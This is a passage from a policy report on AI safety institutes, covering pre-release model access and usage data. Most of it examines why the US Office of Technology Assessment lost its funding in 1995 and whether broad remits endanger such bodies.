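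Suppose developers voluntarily give an institute four weeks with eight of every ten new models, or 32 weeks of access. A law that guaranteed two weeks with all ten would provide only 20 weeks, but it might still be better, because the two models that companies withhold could be the two that most need testing. Parliament could also require the two weeks and let companies offer more, though nobody can be sure how many still would. The European Union's AI Office is both a tester and a regulator, so it is the best place to look for evidence as it gains experience.

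The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a different way to reduce companies' influence over testing. It overstates the problem when it complains that safety claims rely entirely on tests by developers or by outside firms the developers choose, since the British and American institutes also test models. But its proposed clearinghouse would accredit and help fund independent evaluators, which could make it harder for a company to pick a lenient one.

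The case for compelling developers to share usage data is stronger than the case for compelling them to share unreleased models. Usage data concern products that people in the country already use, so a government has a clear claim to ask about them and does not risk losing early access. One precedent is the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to give approved researchers data for studying risks to society. Another is in Britain, where the UK Statistics Authority has been able since 2017 to require larger businesses to supply data for official statistics, though it might struggle to enforce that against an American company that keeps its records abroad.

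If Parliament wanted stronger powers over AI usage data, it could give them to the Statistics Authority or Ofcom, neither of which depends on developers for early access to models. UK AISI could then advise on which records to request and help interpret them. A developer that resented a request might still retaliate against the institute because both bodies belong to the same state, but it would have a weaker excuse for doing so.

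## Whether broad remits endanger technology assessment bodies

A government or legislature can close an AI safety institute. Supporters of a narrow remit can argue that a body that studies a technology's wider consequences will eventually anger someone who controls its budget. The best-known body to be closed is the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress for two decades before losing its funding in 1995. OTA had a very broad remit and many critics, but agencies with equally broad remits survived the same round of cuts, and the OTA reports that caused the most lasting resentment dealt with a narrow technical question.

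### How OTA worked

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) through the Technology Assessment Act of 1972. Members wanted early warning of what new technologies might do, but Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited*, thinks they mainly wanted technical advice from outside the executive branch. The act covered "physical, biological, economic, social, and political" effects, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. That remit is about as broad as any proposed for an AI safety institute. The act also required executive departments to give OTA the statistics it asked for, a power that neither UK AISI nor the US center has.

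Twelve members of Congress, three from each party in each chamber, governed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). This board appointed the director, approved each study and, before a report came out, confirmed that staff had consulted the relevant interests and outside reviewers. In *Technology Assessment*, Blair (1994), an assistant director of OTA, describes a board member who voted to release a study of the textile industry and attacked some of its policy options in a press release the next day. Blair thought both actions were proper.

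The board worked less well at first. Members placed their own aides on OTA's staff, and in 1977 a Republican quit, complaining that the Democratic chairman, Senator Edward Kennedy, had made the board a "one-man operation". According to The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*, a new director, Russell Peterson, then stopped members from placing aides, although one senator privately threatened to halve OTA's budget.

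A study usually began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee, and OTA also required the agreement of the committee's senior minority member. Staff defined the question and took a proposal to the board. They then appointed an advisory panel of experts and interested parties, hired contractors, held workshops and sent drafts to as many as a hundred reviewers. The final report set out the options and the likely consequences of each, but seldom made recommendations. According to Blair, a typical study took 18 to 24 months and had direct costs of about $500,000.

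OTA's work could clearly affect legislation. When a congressional committee asked about polygraphs in 1983, OTA's staff reviewed the existing research and found no scientific support for using them to screen employees. In 1988, Congress strictly limited employers' use of polygraphs.

By 1995 OTA had a budget of about $22 million and roughly 190 staff, including temporary ones. It had produced about 750 publications of all kinds.

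### The votes of 1995

Republicans won control of both chambers in November 1994 after promising to cut Congress's own spending. Their first budget for the legislative branch left out the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

Amo Houghton, the Republican who chaired OTA's board, tried to save it by cutting its budget to $15 million and moving it into the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' research questions. AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), from the American Institute of Physics, describes what happened in the House that June. The rescue failed by 213 votes to 214. Democrats protested that the leadership had ignored two members who were trying to vote, and House leaders agreed to cancel the result. The next vote went in OTA's favor, 220 to 204. (The Congressional Research Service's history says the plan failed, but a Senate report quoted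 in the same history says the House adopted it.)

The Senate rejected a similar plan on July 20 by 54 votes to 45, according to AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995). A week later, negotiators from the two chambers agreed to close the agency. COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) reported that they shared Democratic senator Harry Reid's view that it was "a luxury".

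After that, members could only accept or reject the whole $2.18 billion budget. The House accepted it 305 to 101 on September 6, and the roll call in the Congressional Record (1995) lists Houghton among those in favor. OTA closed on September 29.

President Clinton vetoed the bill four days later, but not to save OTA. In his *Message to the House of Representatives*, Clinton (1995) called the bill "disciplined" and objected that Congress had finished only two of its 13 spending bills. The same provisions became law in November. Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so OTA still exists in law, without money or staff.

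### Why OTA?

Peterson's time as director provides the best evidence that breadth was OTA's problem, but the dispute that preceded his resignation was about one subject. He had OTA publish its own list of priorities, which *Office of Technology Assessment*, an encyclopedia entry, says ranged from uses of technology in space to its effects on inflation and employment. The list also proposed a study of population growth and mentioned contraception, which angered Orrin Hatch, a Republican senator on the board. Peterson resigned in early 1979 after Hatch attacked him. Hatch had not objected to the length of the list, and in 1995 he cosponsored the Senate's attempt to save OTA.

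Ron Packard, the House Republican in charge of the bill, did complain in 1995 that OTA had extended its mission "to other areas beyond science". His main charge, however, was that it duplicated other agencies. A broad remit makes that charge easier to bring, since a body that studies everything overlaps with everyone, and an AI safety institute that counted jobs would hear it from labor departments. Members of Congress had raised the same worry before OTA existed, though, and some of the agencies that it supposedly duplicated had remits at least as broad. A summary in the Congressional Record (1995) for November 2 shows how they fared in the same bill:

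| Agency | What it studied | 1996 budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OTA | Any technology and its effects | Closed, with $6.1 million for closing costs |
| General Accounting Office | Any federal program | Cut by 15%, with more to follow |
| Congressional Research Service | Any question from a member of Congress | Unchanged |
| Congressional Budget Office | The budget and the cost of legislation | Up by $1.1 million and 13 posts |

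The agency with the narrowest remit did best, which is some evidence that broad remits endanger such agencies. But the General Accounting Office and the Congressional Research Service survived with remits that covered almost anything.

**Missile defense.** In 1984 OTA published a paper on whether lasers and similar weapons in space could shoot down nuclear missiles, as President Reagan hoped. A physicist wrote it under contract, without the usual advisory panel, and concluded that the chance of an effective shield was too remote to guide national policy. The Pentagon and the White House objected strenuously. OTA's fuller reports in 1985 and 1988 were also pessimistic, and Democrats used the 1988 report to argue for scaling back the missile defense program. Republican senator Jesse Helms said that year that OTA no longer even pretended to be objective.

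According to The New Atlantis, many leading Republicans still resented those reports in 1995 and thought OTA too liberal to fund, but they rarely admitted it publicly, which makes the explanation hard to check. Republicans controlled the Senate when the first two reports came out, and OTA's budget still kept growing, so resentment alone wasn't enough to close the agency. It may have mattered much more once Republicans controlled both chambers.

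These reports count against the view that a narrow remit keeps an assessment body safe. Whether a laser can destroy a missile is a question about what a technology can do, much like whether an AI model can break into a network. OTA would still have had this fight if it had studied only such questions and never technology's effects on society.

Robert Walker, who chaired the House Science Committee, complained that OTA's reports often arrived after Congress had made its decision. The complaint had merit, because each Congress lasts two years and a study requested at the start might not be ready until the end. Board members had already told the director appointed in 1993 that he needed to speed things up. But the House committee that proposed closing OTA suggested the National Academy of Sciences as one substitute, and the academies' reports often took even longer. Slowness probably reduced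 support for OTA without being the deciding reason for its closure.

The new majority in Congress wanted to show that it would cut its own spending before anyone else's. "We are cutting ourselves first," Packard told the House in September. *Bring in the Nerds* (Graves and Kosar, 2018) also describes the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) as part of a drive to cut Congress first. Vic Fazio, a Democrat who tried to save OTA, called the closure "symbolically important" to the office's opponents in The Washington Spectator's *The Quiet Defunding of the OTA*.

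This best explains the timing. A few conservatives had tried to end OTA's funding in 1993, under a Democratic majority, and failed. The budget figures also suggest that the symbolism of closing an entire agency mattered more than the money. Houghton's plan would have cost $15 million, and the final bill was $114.7 million under its spending limit. The General Accounting Office lost $75 million, more than three times OTA's whole budget, but stayed open.

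The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had few defenders. It worked mainly for committee chairs, and the New Atlantis says the many new members of Congress hardly knew it existed. Robert Filner, a Democratic congressman at the time, later said that OTA "didn't have much political support", according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*.

OTA had plenty of supporters, with 220 votes in the House and 45 in the Senate, but the votes suggest that most of them didn't think saving it was worth rejecting a whole budget. Even Houghton wouldn't go that far. The Congressional Budget Office was in a stronger position because members needed its cost estimates to pass bills, whereas they could pass a bill without a two-year study of the technology involved.

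Several of these causes probably combined to end OTA. The new majority wanted a visible cut, and OTA was small, had annoyed some of the majority's leaders and did nothing that Congress needed every week. Its broad remit probably contributed, mostly by making it easier to believe the charge that OTA duplicated other agencies' work, but nothing in the record suggests that a narrower OTA would have survived.

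Reviving OTA has proved harder than closing it. In 2004, the House voted 252 to 115 against restoring some of the agency's abilities (AIP, *House Rejects Rep. Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability*, 2004). In 2017 and 2018, it rejected proposals to restart OTA, the second of which requested just $2.5 million (Nextgov, *Congress Says It Doesn’t Need a Tech Advisory Office*, 2018).

### Other technology assessment bodies

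Congress eventually restored some technology assessment inside the General Accounting Office, which became the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in 2004. In 2001, Congress told the agency to spend up to $500,000 on a trial. The agency produced a report on using fingerprints and other biometrics at the border, drawing on advice from 35 outside experts.

European parliaments set up their own bodies. Germany's Office of Technology Assessment at the Bundestag has operated since 1990, and the European Parliament's panel, STOA, since 1987. The Danish Board of Technology, founded in 1986, became famous for consensus conferences, at which ordinary citizens question experts and write a joint verdict. The Danish government ended the board's grant around the start of 2012, and the board carried on as a private foundation that depends on project funding.

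| Body | Remit | Host | Protection | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OTA (US) | All effects of technology | None; separate agency of Congress | Its own law; board split evenly between the parties | Lost its funding after 21 years of work |
| GAO's technology assessments (US) | Technologies that matter to Congress, and their effects | Large audit agency | The host's other work; no law of their own | Continuing since 2002 |
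| Office of Technology Assessment at the Bundestag (Germany) | Technology's effects on society, the economy and the environment | Research institute in Karlsruhe, under contract | Parliament's rules of procedure; contracts lasting several years | Continuing since 1990 |
| STOA (European Parliament) | Long-term questions about science and technology | Parliament's own research service | A panel of members drawn from many committees | Continuing since 1987 |
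| Danish Board of Technology | Technology's effects, and public debate about them | None; separate public body | Its own law from 1995 | Lost its state grant after about 25 years |

All five bodies had broad remits, so breadth can't explain why two of them lost their funding and three didn't. How each body was protected fits the outcomes better. OTA and the Danish Board each had their own law and budget, and both lost their funding. The three that continued belong to a larger organization or work under contract to a parliament. This plausibly helps because a legislature can close a separate agency by deleting one budget line, but to close GAO's technology team it would have to single out one part of an agency it relies on for audits.

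Public involvement gave the Danish Board only limited protection. The Board was known worldwide for consulting ordinary people, whereas critics had faulted OTA for lacking a good way to hear from them.

With only five cases, the two bodies that lost funding would be the two without hosts one time in ten even if having a host made no difference. Even that figure overstates the evidence, because the pattern is easy to find once the outcomes are known. The Congressional Budget Office doesn't fit the pattern either, since it had its own law and budget but gained staff in 1995. More than a dozen legislatures have some kind of technology assessment body, and a proper test would cover all of them.

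Together, the five bodies have worked on public money for about 145 years and lost funding twice, or roughly once every 70 years. This rough rate is reassuring for broad bodies, but it doesn't show how much breadth adds to the risk, because the group includes no narrow bodies for comparison. Suppose monitoring society raised an institute's chance of closure from 1% a year to 2%. Over ten years, the chance would rise from about 10% to 18%. A director would have reason to worry about that increase, but five cases are far too few to reveal it.

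A technology assessment program can also survive but produce much less. The Congressional Research Service counts 16 technology assessments by GAO between 2002 and April 2020, fewer than one a year, whereas OTA published 20 to 30 reports a year in its mature years. In 2004 a Senate committee told GAO to take on only assessments that the leaders of both chambers supported. Such a rule avoids making enemies partly by excluding contested subjects. GAO created a larger science and technology team in 2019 and planned to expand it from 49 people to as many as 140, though the team also audits federal programs.

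### The AI institutes

The US AI Safety Institute's focus on national security may have helped it survive the change of government in 2025. That would fit the view of Araujo, Fort and Guest, who thought a small expert body could avoid much political friction, but they wrote in 2024, before the change. When the institute got a new name in June 2025, Lutnick and Carson commented on what it would do, not on whether its narrow remit had helped it survive.

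The institute's narrow remit gave it limited protection at best. It came close to deep cuts and was renamed, and NIST, its parent agency, lost staff. ARIA, the NIST program that studied people using AI, seems to have fared worse than the institute, which is some evidence that work on social effects is more vulnerable. But this is a single comparison, and ARIA was a research program, whereas the institute had a director and agreements with developers.

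British experience suggests that a broad remit need not endanger an institute. UK AISI announced its monitoring team in May 2025, and the team has since outlasted a prime minister and the department it belonged to. But the team is small and left out bias, which ministers had just excluded. As with Hatch and contraception, a single contested subject seems to have caused more trouble than the breadth of the remit.

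OTA's fate also suggests that a founding law would protect an institute less than its supporters might expect. The House bill of June 2026 would give the US center a basis in law, but Congress would still have to fund it each year, and could stop without repealing anything. South Korea's institute could also lose its funding, despite its place in the AI Basic Act. UK AISI and the US center have no such law, but each has a host organization, which may protect it more. An institute could also make itself harder to close by producing something that officials need regularly, as the Congressional Budget Office does. Test results that ministers use to decide on cyber defenses might qualify, but a yearly report on human influence probably wouldn't.

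OTA's rule that both parties had to support a study could be adapted for monitoring. A cross-party committee of legislators could choose the subjects, so that no minister or director would have to take the blame for a study of job losses. But the committee might avoid the most contested subjects, which could be the ones that most need study.

A harder choice is whether to fund monitoring separately from testing. The three missile defense reports were about 0.4% of OTA's publications, but the whole agency closed, including its work on dementia and drug prices. If an AI safety institute paid for testing and monitoring from one budget, an unpopular finding about jobs could endanger its tests for biological weapons. A separate budget would reduce that danger but make monitoring easier for a hostile minister to cut.
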